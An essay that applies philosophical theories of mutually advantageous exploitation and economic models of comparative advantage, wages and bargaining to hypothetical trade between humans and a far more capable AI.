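# Mutually Advantageous Exploitation in Trade Between Humans and Superior AI

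## Trade that benefits both sides and is still unfair

Mutually advantageous exploitation is a trade that leaves both sides better off than no trade would, but in which one side takes unfair advantage of the other. The standard example is a hiker lost in the desert who will die without water. A stranger with a spare bottle offers it to her for $1,000. She is right to pay, since her life is worth far more to her than $1,000, and the stranger gives up something almost worthless to him. Nobody has lied to her or threatened her. Many people still think the stranger did wrong, but it is hard to say what the wrong was, because nobody would have blamed him if he had stayed at home and she had died.

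Philosophers and economists usually debate such trades using human examples, such as a factory owner who pays sweatshop wages or a shopkeeper who doubles his prices after a storm. The same debate applies to trade between people and a superior AI, meaning an AI system, or a group of them, far more capable than any human at nearly all economically useful work, including bargaining. Such an AI could often be in the stranger's position. It would have something the human badly needs, a good estimate of the most she would pay, and little need to trade with her in particular. Treating an AI as a trading party requires no view about its inner life. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, infers an AI's preferences from what it reliably does, and notes that when the AI is only a tool, the people who control it are the other party.

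### Unfair advantage

In the sense that interests moral philosophers, exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them. Not all advantage-taking is unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a chess player who exploits a weakness in his opponent's defence, which nobody condemns. Benefiting from someone's desperation is not always unfair either. In *Exploitation*, an earlier version of the same entry, Wertheimer and Zwolinski (2001) point out that a surgeon who charges a reasonable fee for a life-saving operation does not exploit the patient, although the patient would never have agreed to it if her life were not in danger. *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange* (Guzmán and Munger, 2013) discusses a passage in which David Hume held that a badly wounded man must keep his promise to pay a surgeon, even though the promise differs little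 from one made to a robber. If the surgeon who charges a reasonable fee does nothing wrong, the hiker's desperation alone cannot show that the stranger does, so the terms of their trade must also matter.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes terms unfair. Vrousalis sorts the theories by whether they locate the wrong in an injury to the other party's good, to her dignity or rights, or to her freedom. A few philosophers would drop unfairness from the definition of exploitation. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, argued that exploitation is nearly always bad but not unjust by definition, so a fundamentally just society could still have pervasive exploitation.

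The exploiter must also gain something. A hospital that works its interns long hours for low pay may be exploiting them, but a senior doctor who merely insults them is abusing them rather than exploiting them, because he gains nothing from it. This requirement matters for AI because many fears about advanced AI concern people whom no employer wants at any wage. Such people may be very badly off, and their society may wrong them by leaving them that way, but nobody exploits them unless somebody profits from their idleness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the unemployed today.

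Some exploitation is plainly harmful. Slavery leaves its victims far worse off than they would otherwise be, and the harm and coercion are enough to explain why it is wrong. Mutually advantageous exploitation, by contrast, leaves the weaker party with a net gain. The gain is net because even in a good bargain people nearly always give up something they would rather keep, such as a buyer's money or a worker's free afternoon.

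Wertheimer and Zwolinski use the case of a hardware store that raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 when a blizzard arrives. If a shovel is worth $40 to a customer that morning, buying one leaves her $10 better off than going without, but $15 worse off than paying the ordinary price. Whether the store has made her worse off depends on whether the baseline for comparison is no transaction or a fair one. One could say that the store harms her because she does worse than she would at a fair price. Wertheimer and Zwolinski reply that this label would not remove the difference between someone who loses by both comparisons and someone who loses only by comparison with a fair deal. The usual and clearer convention is to call a trade harmful only if it leaves a person worse off than no trade would.

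The most discussed cases are trades that benefit both parties and to which both agree. Wertheimer, whose 1996 book set the terms of the modern debate, concentrated on these. It is hard to explain how anyone could do wrong by helping a person, with her agreement, on terms she prefers to no trade. Some writers conclude that nobody could. According to the nonworseness claim, such a trade cannot be morally worse than not trading if both sides were entitled to refuse. Guzmán and Munger (2019) weigh this claim against the demand for true voluntariness in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*.

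The examples so far have been single transactions, but exploitation can also be structural, when rules tilt a whole range of bargains toward one group. Marx thought of capitalism this way, and some feminist philosophers have said the same of traditional marriage. The two kinds often occur together, because a system of property or custom leaves some people with poor alternatives and particular employers or buyers then profit from this. But they call for different remedies. An AI firm that underpays a worker could correct this by paying her more, but a raise from one firm would not fix rules that gave AI firms all the land and machinery.

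Philosophers worried about such trades long before anyone called them exploitation. In the *Summa Theologiae* (*Question 77. Cheating, which is committed in buying and selling*), Thomas Aquinas allowed a seller to charge for any loss the sale causes him, but not to raise the price because the buyer's need is great, since the need is not his to sell. John Locke gave ordinary sellers more freedom to set prices. In his manuscript *Venditio*, dated 1695, he describes a merchant who sells corn at 5 shillings a bushel in Ostend and at 20 in Dunkirk, where people are nearly starving. Locke considers this just as long as the merchant charges everyone in Dunkirk the same price. But he says that a ship's master with a spare anchor may not charge a ship in distress more than he would charge a buyer who could do without it. Guzmán and Munger explain these verdicts by a single doctrine, in which what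 matters is whether sellers compete. Mack (2024), in *John Locke on Just Price*, thinks that many of Locke's verdicts are implausible or inconsistent with one another, but finds a sounder doctrine in an argument Locke makes almost in passing, which upholds both a law of trade and a law of charity and holds that charity sometimes comes first. Marx moved the question from goods to labour. He argued that workers who own no means of production must sell their labour power for less than the value of what they make, and that the capitalist keeps the difference.

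### Dividing the surplus

In economics, a party's outside option is what it gets if the trade does not happen. Its reservation price is the worst price at which it would still trade. This depends on the outside option, so a worker who can earn $20 an hour next door will not accept $15 here for the same work. The surplus is the total gain from the trade, which is the most the buyer would pay minus the least the seller would accept. If the owner of an old television would take $50 for it and a buyer would pay up to $100, the surplus is $50. At a price of $75 each side gains $25; at $95 the seller gains $45 and the buyer $5. Any price between $50 and $100 leaves both better off than without the trade, but each extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. For this reason Wertheimer and Zwolinski reject the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that nobody gains at the other's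 expense in a mutually beneficial deal.

The exploiter in a trade may not be the side that takes more of the surplus. In the desert case, suppose the hiker values her life at $1 million and the bottle costs the stranger almost nothing. The surplus is then about $1 million, and at a price of $1,000 the hiker gets 99.9 percent of it. If taking most of the surplus were exploitation, she would be exploiting him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a reason to doubt that an unequal split can explain every case of exploitation, and philosophers have proposed several other standards of fairness, including basic needs and the price in a competitive market.

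Two imaginary trades with a superior AI illustrate how a trade can benefit both sides and still be unfair. In **Cure**, an AI sells a patient a treatment for $200,000. The treatment costs the AI $10 to provide, the patient values it at $1,000,000, and no one else offers it. In **Hire**, an AI firm pays a human worker $3 an hour for labour that earns the firm $100 an hour. Her only alternative pays $2 an hour.

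| | Least the seller would accept | Most the buyer would pay | Price | Surplus | Weaker party's gain | Stronger party's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | about $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | about $1,000,000 | $999,000 | about $1,000 |
| Cure | $10 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $999,990 | $800,000 | $199,990 |
| Hire (per hour) | $2 | $100 | $3 | $98 | $1 | $97 |

The price in Cure is 20,000 times the cost, yet the patient keeps about four fifths of the surplus. In Hire the worker keeps about one percent. Someone who judges fairness by how the surplus is split will object to Hire but may accept Cure. Aquinas would have judged by the markup over cost, and anyone who does so will find Cure outrageous.

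Hire adapts an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in which the employer gains only $10 an hour from the work, with the same $3 wage and $2 alternative. The surplus in that example is $8, and the worker gets an eighth of it. If her output rises to $100, she still earns $3 and gains $1, while the firm's gain rises from $7 to $97. As long as her alternative stays at $2 and no rival firm bids for her, nothing in the bargain forces the firm to share what a more capable partner adds to her work.

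### Legal, permissible, benign

Trades can add up to economic dominance, which is control of most wealth and production, gained by lawful exchange and investment rather than force. Such dominance might bring a decisive strategic advantage, a term popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a lead over all rivals large enough to give its holder complete control of the world if it chose to use it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that a country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without aggression or any breach of international norms, though probably only if it worked hard to keep others from copying its technology. If it started with more than half of world output, it could choose to accept only the trades that kept it on course. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two competing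 blocs and finds that an early lead either fades or reinforces itself until the follower cannot restore the balance. Sytsma distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the intention to do so, which matters here because an AI might hold such a position for centuries and never abuse it. Both works are about countries or blocs, and Sytsma sets aside the possibility that the AI escapes its owners' control, so neither is direct evidence about AI systems that trade on their own behalf.

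A trade, or the social order that many trades produce, can be legal, permissible, or benign. It is legal if it breaks no law in force. It is permissible if nobody taking part acts wrongly. It is benign if it leaves the people who have to live with it in a good position, taking into account their gains, how secure those gains are, and what others have the power to do to them.

Aquinas distinguished what is legal from what is morally permissible. In New Advent's text of the *Summa*, he wrote that human law has to govern people who lack virtue, so it treats most unfair prices as though they were lawful, without approving of them. It requires restitution only when the excess is too great, for instance when a deceived party loses more than half the just price. Wertheimer distinguished whether an exploitative trade is wrong from whether outsiders should step in, and a trade may well be wrong even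 though the law should leave it alone.

Permissible trades may not be benign, especially when there are many of them. Suppose ten million patients buy Cure and, for now, that no single sale wrongs anyone. Each patient is alive and, by her own estimate, $800,000 better off. Together they have paid the seller $2 trillion. No patient considered what the seller could do with that much money, and it would have been foolish of her to refuse the treatment for that reason.

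Whether a trade leaves someone "better off" also depends on what it is compared with. Hire does not say why the worker's alternative is $2 an hour. It may always have been $2, but suppose she earned $30 before AI firms took over her trade and drove down every other wage in town. The offer of $3 is then $1 an hour better than her alternative, but $27 an hour worse than what she earned before the firms existed. Mohseni argues more generally that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the bargaining failed, and against a much stronger party that can be less than it had before the two met. In Mohseni's model, if a breakdown would leave humans with half of their pre-AI welfare, they do better to accept a peaceful agreement that leaves them with 60 percent than to hold out. Both sides gain from this agreement compared with a breakdown, but humans are still worse off than they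 were before AI.

Suppose superior AI came to own most of the world's wealth through trades like these, without theft, fraud or threats, and every human who traded with it ended up better off than if she had refused. Would those gains make the AI's economic dominance benign, or would it only be legal?

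## When people would gain from trading with a far more capable AI

That question assumes that people and a superior AI would both gain from trading with each other, which is not obvious. Suppose the AI trades rather than simply taking what it wants. Economists since David Ricardo have argued that someone who is worse at every task could still have something to sell, because the gains from trade depend on what each side gives up to make a good, not on who makes it faster. The party that gives up less of other goods to make a good has a comparative advantage in it, even if the other party is better at making everything.

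### Designs and meals

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 designs or cook 100 meals, and a person can make one design or cook one meal. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up ten designs for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. If she trades it meals for between one and ten designs each, both gain.

Suppose she works eight hours a day, and on her own would cook three meals and make five designs. If she instead cooks eight meals and trades five of them for 1.1 designs each, she ends the day with three meals and 5.5 designs, half a design more than before. The AI can make 50 designs in the three minutes it would have needed to cook those five meals, and it keeps 44.5 after giving her 5.5. The surplus is 45 designs, and the AI gets about 99 percent of it. At 5.5 designs a meal they would split the surplus equally, and at 9.9 she would get about 99 percent.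 Comparative advantage guarantees that both gain at any of these exchange rates, but it doesn't determine which rate they trade at.

The gain may also be small. The surplus comes from the difference between the number of designs she gives up to make a meal and the number the AI gives up. An AI that could make 1,000 designs or 990 meals an hour would be more productive than the first one, but it would give up only about 1.01 designs per meal, so the surplus on five meals would be about a twentieth of a design. If it were exactly 1,000 times faster than her at both tasks, there would be no surplus. Trading with her also takes time. The first AI could make the whole surplus of 45 designs in 2 minutes and 42 seconds, so if ordering, checking and collecting the meals took longer than that, no price she would accept would make the trade worthwhile for the AI.

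How she and the AI divide the surplus depends mostly on whether AIs compete for her work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, points out that Ricardo's theory does not require both sides to specialise. When one side is much larger, the small side cannot supply everything the large side wants, so the large side keeps making both goods and its own costs set the price. An AI economy that wanted millions of meals would cook most of them itself at a cost of ten designs each, and rival AI firms would bid for her meals until the price was close to ten designs. She would get nearly all of the surplus. A single AI buyer, or several that coordinated, could hold the price close to one design. This is why *Why I'm worried about job loss* (2026), a reply to an optimistic essay by David Oks, argues that comparative advantage should not reassure us. People could keep a comparative advantage in a few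 leftover tasks while their wages collapsed and the owners of AI captured the gains.

### When AI labour can be copied

In this example, the AI gives up more valuable work by cooking only because its hours are scarce. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, republished in 2026) states this condition explicitly. Suppose a unit of computing power (compute) can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 as an AI engineer, using it for the appointment wastes $1,000, so the patient should see the human. The argument needs a limit on AI that does not also apply to people, and compute is the obvious candidate. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies the same reasoning to radiologists, who keep the work of talking to patients because the compute could be used to read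 thousands of other scans.

The result changes if anyone can buy more compute. If compute costs $900 a unit, a patient gains $100 from seeing the AI doctor, so the human doctor can charge at most $100 for her hour. At $800 or less, patients would prefer the AI even if the human doctor worked for free.

The same thing can happen to the cook. Suppose running another copy of the AI costs $20 an hour. A copy can make designs for 2 cents each or cook meals for 20 cents each, not counting ingredients, and nobody will pay the cook more than 20 cents for an hour's cooking. Her 20 cents still buys ten designs, so she gets the best price that comparative advantage allows. But she cannot live on 20 cents an hour if housing, food and power cost her $4 for every hour she works.

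Cheap copies also affect Hire, the trade in which an AI firm pays a worker $3 an hour for labour that earns it $100. Once AI can do the same work for $5 an hour, the firm would pay her at most $5. Her alternative is still $2, so the surplus shrinks from $98 to $3. Her $1 gain is now a third of the surplus instead of about one percent, so the split looks much fairer even though she is no better off.

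Noahpinion expects AI to stay scarce because a richer society keeps finding more valuable uses for it and chip factories double in cost every four years. But a finite stock of chips may not keep compute expensive. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) simulated two economies as automation improved. In one, compute was a fixed input that technology made steadily more productive, and compute owners' income from it fell from 64.28 to almost nothing. In the other, compute put a hard limit on output that demand kept reaching, and the owners' income rose from 445.50 to 606.53. So whether compute stays expensive depends on whether people keep wanting more than it can deliver.

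### Restrepo's model

Restrepo worked out what happens to wages once compute can do every job. His two main assumptions are that the stock of compute grows without limit and that some finite amount of it can eventually do each kind of work, including physical work, since computers can control machines. He also assumes competitive markets, so that workers and computers earn what they add to output, and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output.

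He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. The economy cannot keep growing unless it does more bottleneck work, but it can grow while supplementary work stays the same. If people alone did some bottleneck task, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and it would pay to move compute into that task. So AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it too. When all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

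Y = A × (Q + the sum over all skills of CEU × H)

Q is the stock of compute, and A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. H is the number of people with a given skill, and CEU is the compute needed to replace one of them at the task where that takes the most compute. Each worker earns A × CEU, the value of the compute she saves. People who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than this, because otherwise automating their work would also be profitable.

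Wages therefore stay above zero, but they stop growing while output keeps rising with Q. Labour's share of income cannot exceed human brains' share of all computing power, which goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations per second for a brain and 10^54 for all the computers civilisation might one day build. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total.

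A tiny share of a vast economy could still be a good income, and Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AI. If a small fraction of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn their old wages there, assuming constant returns. But a competitive economy already uses everyone's labour where it adds most, so moving them could not raise total output. Their wages outside the zone must then be at least as high as inside it.

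The argument concerns total wages, so particular workers can still lose. In Restrepo's account of the transition, when progress in algorithms sets the pace, people's pay drops suddenly once AI learns the last task that only they could do. The argument also requires compute and labour to be the only scarce inputs. If the zone needs land and energy, its inhabitants have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts this but thinks the damage would be limited, because AI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that people's combined income from wages and land would still rise, since people own the land.

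In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They note that Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's workers start from a partly automated economy, and wages have fallen in the past when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. They also doubt that workers would keep earning what they add to output if the owners of AI had overwhelming political power.

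Other models differ from Restrepo's mainly in what they assume AI can do, and how soon. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adapts his model to the observation that walking and handling objects can take far more computation than mathematics. If physical bottleneck tasks need enough compute, people keep doing them for a long time and labour keeps a positive share of income. The share stays positive permanently only if compute stops growing or can never do those tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the period to 2030, largely because it leaves out advances in robotics. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Wages end up 11.5 percent lower in cognitive jobs than they would have been without AI, and 34 percent higher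 in all other jobs. Electricians gain in this scenario because AI cannot yet do their work, which protects them less than comparative advantage would if it held against an AI that could do everything.

People may also want humans to do some things, however good machines are at them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild taste for live concerts could in principle push labour's share of income toward 100 percent, if people lost interest in machine-made goods as these multiplied while the supply of human performers stayed fixed. But Forethought expects the share to fall toward zero, because other things, such as natural beaches, will also stay scarce, and because going to a human concert leaves less time for better machine-made entertainment. Forethought takes no position on whether wages will rise. They do in the simplest models, but it thinks they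 could also fall to zero.

### Wages below subsistence

Korinek (2021) explained in a set of slides how trade could leave people unable to support themselves. If AI machines can replace a worker, competition sets her wage at the cost of using the machines, which may be less than she needs to live on. Horses are the usual precedent. Charles Dillon's *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that the world's horse population has fallen by 40 percent since 1890, and Europe's by 90 percent. Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but that did not make them worth keeping. Dillon explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximise output, but not what anyone earns. When a commenter objected that the principle would not apply to AI, Dillon replied that it almost always applies in theory, but that human wages can still go to zero.

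Tabarrok's *What about the horses* (2025) gives the fullest optimistic reply. He argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, meaning that an engine was better by about the same factor at every job a horse did. But an AI might be worth 1,000 software engineers and only two economists. Economists find that even graduates and non-graduates are imperfect substitutes, and AIs differ from people much more than those two groups differ from each other. When substitutes are imperfect, more AI labour lets a person produce more in an hour, because each person frees some AI to do what it does best.

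Tabarrok concedes that wages may still fall, because AI could make the things people produce so abundant that prices drop faster than output rises. So he relies on two further differences between people and horses. First, people can use new technology and capital, as a farmer does when driving a tractor. Second, people own the AIs and will spend much of their new income on things that other people make.

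The first of these depends on how fast AI spreads. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models a race between automation, which takes tasks away from workers, and the accumulation of capital, which makes their remaining work more valuable. If automation is slow enough, wages grow indefinitely. Above a certain speed, wages level off and labour's share of income goes to zero. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) treats the limiting case in which AI and labour are perfect substitutes. If other capital is held fixed, adding AI then lowers both wages and the income each unit of AI earns for its owner.

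Readers of Tabarrok's essay objected that AIs need not be perfect substitutes for people in order to replace them. If an engine has more horsepower and more torque than a horse, a buyer will choose the engine, even if its advantage in one is ten times its advantage in the other. That choice is correct when factories can build an engine for every job. It would be a mistake if engines were in fixed supply, because using one for ploughing would leave another job undone. Another reader estimated that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and costs around $300,000, while producing a new AI worker takes 20 minutes. A third pointed out that a person needs about 100 watts to stay alive, so if an AI that does better work needs 10 watts, no buyer would pay her more than the AI costs. Leaving hardware aside, that wage would cover only a tenth of the energy she needs. She would still be better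 off than if she earned nothing, so the trade is mutually advantageous even though she cannot survive on it.

Tabarrok's strongest point is therefore that people own the AIs, since people with capital do not have to live on wages. But this does not help people without capital, and it fails if superior AIs own themselves and trade on their own behalf. The income from AI labour would then go to the AIs, who may have no use for human services such as haircuts or live music, and their share of the world's wealth could grow over time. Noahpinion also assumes that people own the AI, and lists among its worries that this might change.

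### Better off than what?

Someone who can live on what she earns from a trade may still gain by one baseline and lose by another. There are at least four to choose from:

1. She alone refuses the trade.
2. Nobody trades with AI.
3. She trades, but on fair terms.
4. People hold what they were entitled to before the AI arrived.

Consider a valley of 1,000 households. Each earns $100 a day and pays a local landowner $40 for housing and power, which leaves it with $60. An AI firm buys the landowner's land and power station for slightly more than they are worth at current rents. It then offers every household a daily service that is worth $40 to them for $25, so each household that buys it gains $15. But the service needs data centres, which compete with the households for land and power, and each household's bill for housing and power rises from $40 to $65. Suppose also that a fair price for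 the service would be $20, and that the landowner's grandfather had cheated the households' grandparents out of the land.

| Baseline | What a household would have | What it has with the trade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| This household alone refuses | $35 | $50 | +$15 |
| Nobody trades with AI | $60 | $50 | −$10 |
| The service sells at a fair price | $55 | $50 | −$5 |
| Households own the land, as they were entitled to | $100 | $50 | −$50 |

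Each household is right to buy the service, because refusing would lower the bill by two or three cents but cost the household $15. Yet every household would be better off if the AI firm had never come.

People as a whole lose too, even with the landowner included. Before the firm arrived, he and his tenants together had $100 a day per household. Now the tenants have $50 and his investment pays him about $40, for a total of about $90. The firm owns the land and collects the higher rents, so the rest of what the tenants lost doesn't go to any human. If the landowner had kept the land and charged those rents himself, people in the valley would together have had at least $115 per household, though the tenants would still have had only $50 each. Restrepo's expectation that people's combined income would rise therefore depends on their keeping the land. They might well sell it, since a superior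 AI would be better at predicting its future value.

AI does not necessarily make land more expensive. In Song's model, people divide their spending between an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. Automation raises the price of land only if people spend less overall on the automated good. If cheaper designs lead people to buy so many more that they spend more on designs overall, they have less left to spend on land, and its price falls. But the model assumes that only people buy land, so it leaves out the demand from data centres that raises the bills in the valley.

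Noahpinion's republished essay concludes that the real economic danger of AI is that it will take the land and energy people need, and recommends legal limits on data centres' use of both. Such a law could protect the households in the valley, though no single household could do so by refusing the service.

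## What counts as a fair share of the gains

The $20 fair price for the AI firm's service in the valley example was only a stipulation. Judging a real price requires a standard, as Wertheimer insisted in his 2014 slides on medical trials, *Exploitation in Clinical Research*.

In Cure, an AI charges a patient $200,000 for a treatment that costs it $10 and is worth $1,000,000 to her. In Hire, an AI firm pays a worker $3 for an hour's work that earns the firm $100, and her only alternative pays $2. Four standards of a fair share are worth testing on these cases: equal division of the surplus, basic needs, the bargain two equally skilled negotiators would reach, and the competitive market price.

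### Equal division

People who think a fair exchange is an equal one have to decide what should be equal. The nineteenth-century writer Stephen Pearl Andrews thought it was labour, so that nobody would give more work than he got. That rule would end trade between a person and a superior AI. A cook who spent five hours making five meals would be entitled to five hours of the AI's time, in which it could make 5,000 designs. The AI would never agree, because it could cook the same meals itself in three minutes. Requiring the two goods to be equal in value works no better, since people trade because they value the goods differently.

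The most plausible version divides the surplus equally. The fair price is then halfway between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay:

Fair price = (seller's reservation price + buyer's reservation price) / 2

In Hire, an equal split of the gains gives a wage of ($2 + $100) / 2, or $51 an hour, so the firm underpays the worker by $48. In Cure, it gives a price of $500,005. The patient pays $300,005 less and keeps about 80 percent of the surplus, so by this standard she is exploiting the AI. The hiker in the desert is likewise exploiting the stranger, who could fairly have charged about $500,000 for the water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few current theories of exploitation use an egalitarian standard, largely because of cases like this.

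The result depends partly on measuring gains in money, since what a patient would pay depends on what she owns. A patient who could raise only $20,000 would owe the AI $10,005, and a billionaire who would pay $100 million would owe it about $50 million. But measuring gains in well-being makes the problem worse. The patient gains the rest of her life, while the AI gains a sum it may hardly notice, so it would have to charge her even more to equalise those gains.

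In *Needs Exploitation*, Snyder (2008) uses an example to suggest that a sweatshop worker's desperation matters more than the ratio of the gains. A tycoon sells a painting to a billionaire without having it appraised. The billionaire may get nearly all the surplus, but few people would put the tycoon in the same category as the sweatshop worker.

### Basic needs

The philosopher Ruth Sample thinks exploiters fail to respect the value of the person they deal with. According to Ferguson's *The Paradox of Exploitation* (2013), Sample describes three ways they do this: profiting from an injustice the person has suffered, buying something that ought not to be for sale, and neglecting what the person needs to live well. The third gives a standard for prices, under which a trade is unfair if one side profits from it while ignoring the other's unmet basic needs.

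Snyder proposes a similar standard for employers. Most people accept some duty to help those who lack necessities, but they may usually choose whom to help and when. Snyder argues that an employer loses much of this freedom when it profits from the work of a particular person in need. It must give up as much of its gain as it reasonably can until she reaches a decent minimum. How much is reasonable depends partly on how much she relies on the job. Someone who pays a neighbour's child to wash a car does not owe the child health insurance and a pension, but a full-time employer owes far more to workers who have no other support. The employer may keep enough to flourish and has to give up only the gains that would pay for luxuries.

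Suppose the worker in Hire needs $4 for every hour she works to cover food, housing and power. The firm must then raise her wage from $3 to $4. It still keeps $96 of the $98 surplus, because this standard only sets a floor for the wage and leaves the rest to whoever can get it. Snyder says an employer need not provide for its workers' needs directly where the state already meets them through corporate taxes. So if a tax on AI firms paid for a basic income, the floor would disappear and almost any wage would be acceptable, including the original $3.

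It is not obvious what would count as a luxury for an AI that owned itself. It might need nothing beyond hardware and electricity, in which case it could afford to give its workers everything they lacked. If thousands of people owned the AI, many of them might have no luxuries to give up. Snyder recognises this problem in large companies, and replies that the directors and biggest shareholders usually have the most influence over wages and the most to spare.

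In Cure, the treatment meets the most urgent need there is, so whether the price is fair depends on how much money the patient has left. A patient with $2 million can pay $200,000 and live comfortably, but one with $201,000 and no income will survive the illness and then be destitute. The same price may therefore be fair to the first patient and unfair to the second.

A standard based on needs has serious problems as a general account of fair prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two very poor people can trade fairly even if neither can meet the other's needs, and that one rich person can pay another too little for a yacht. Meeting needs is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair price. It is also unclear what the standard implies for a single apple. The price could hardly be high enough to support the seller for a year, or even for a day if she sells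 hundreds of apples. The standard also creates a risk of moral hazard, because someone who knew that others would have to sell to her cheaply if she became poor might gamble with her savings. The encyclopedia concludes that needs are a better guide to which cases of exploitation are most serious than to which prices are fair.

The account also offers less protection when competition is fierce. Snyder describes Debbie, who makes cheap widgets and would like to pay a living wage, but would be put out of business by her rivals if she did. He thinks she may pay less, as long as she does what she can for her workers in cheaper ways, such as improving safety or subsidising meals. Sample makes a similar exception when no mutually beneficial trade could meet the weaker party's needs. If Debbie's rivals could get the same work from AI for $3.50 an hour, she could not pay people $4 and stay in business.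 Her duty to pay a living wage would lapse just when AI had pushed the going wage below what people need to live on.

### The bargain between equals

Mathematicians and economists have looked for the agreement that two rational people would reach. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described each party by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes she prefers. If u is a party's utility from an agreement and d is her utility if they fail to agree, the Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises

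(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Nash proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** No other available agreement would be better for both parties.
- **Symmetry.** If the parties are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
- **Scale invariance.** The agreement does not depend on the units or the zero point used to measure either party's utility.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing options the parties would not have chosen does not change what they agree on.

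If an extra dollar is worth the same to both parties, maximising the product gives them equal amounts of money, so the fair prices are $500,005 in Cure and $51 in Hire, as under equal division. But an extra dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, which changes the result.

Suppose an AI and a person can share $100 if they agree on a split, and get nothing otherwise. The AI makes millions of such deals, so each dollar is worth about the same to it, and its utility is linear. The person owns $10, and her utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth, which means that every doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her. If she receives x dollars, the product to maximise is

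(100 − x) × ln((10 + x) / 10)

| Person gets | AI gets | Person's gain in utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $90 | 0.69 | 62.4 |
| $20 | $80 | 1.10 | 87.9 |
| $34 | $66 | 1.48 | 97.8 |
| $50 | $50 | 1.79 | 89.6 |
| $70 | $30 | 2.08 | 62.4 |

The product is greatest when she gets about $34. If she had owned $1,000, she would get about $49, and if she had owned $1, she would get only $23. The poorer she is, the smaller her share, because the first few dollars matter so much to her that she would rather settle than risk getting nothing.

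Nash's rule also gives less to the party whose utility levels off sooner when utilities are not logarithmic. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, consider parties whose utilities are their amounts of a resource raised to the exponents p and q, where a smaller exponent means that utility levels off sooner. The first party gets p / (p + q) of the total, so an AI with an exponent of 1 would get two thirds against a person with an exponent of one half. Rasmusen (2020) reaches a similar conclusion in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, using a model in which each side chooses how tough to be and toughness makes a breakdown more likely. The more risk-averse player ends up with less.

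In Cure, suppose the patient has $1.1 million and would pay at most $1 million for the treatment, which would leave her with $100,000. Apart from the treatment's $10 cost, this is the previous example with every figure multiplied by 10,000. Under the rule, she should keep about 34 percent of the surplus, so the AI should charge her about $658,000. In Hire, if the worker's utility is the logarithm of her hourly income, the wage should be about $28 rather than $51.

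A price of $658,000 hardly seems fair for a treatment that costs $10, or fairer than $200,000. The political philosopher Brian Barry defended Nash's solution by imagining that the parties hire an arbitrator. Neither would accept an arbitrator whose decisions were likely to be worse for it than direct bargaining, so an acceptable arbitrator would have to come close to Nash's result. But this explains only why the stronger party would accept the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traveller who has to sell her phone at once because a burglar has emptied her hotel room. With more time she might get $1,000 for it, but she will now accept as little as $100, and the only buyer around will pay up to $200. If their utilities are linear, Nash's solution is $150, because it is calculated from the lowest price she will accept now, whatever caused her desperation.

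Even $34 out of $100 may be more than a person could expect from a superior AI. Nash assumed that the parties were equally skilled at bargaining and that each fully understood the other's preferences. A common way to drop the first assumption is to give one party's gain more weight in the product. If both utilities are linear in money, a party with 90 percent of the weight gets 90 percent of the money. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan derive the weights from the smallest change in utility each party can notice. In their model, an AI would get 90 percent if it could notice changes nine times smaller than a person can. That may be a reasonable prediction of the split, but noticing smaller changes is a strange reason to deserve more.

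### The price in a competitive market

Wertheimer thought that, in a broad range of cases, the fair price is the one that a well-informed buyer and seller, neither of them under pressure, would agree on in a competitive market. This price does not depend on who negotiates better. Richard's *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* illustrates the idea with a motorist stuck in a snowstorm. A passing driver would tow him out for as little as 50, and he would pay up to 100. If she is the only one around, she can charge him 100. If a second driver stops and the two do not collude, the price falls to 50, and neither can make extra money from the motorist's desperation, even though he is just as desperate as before.

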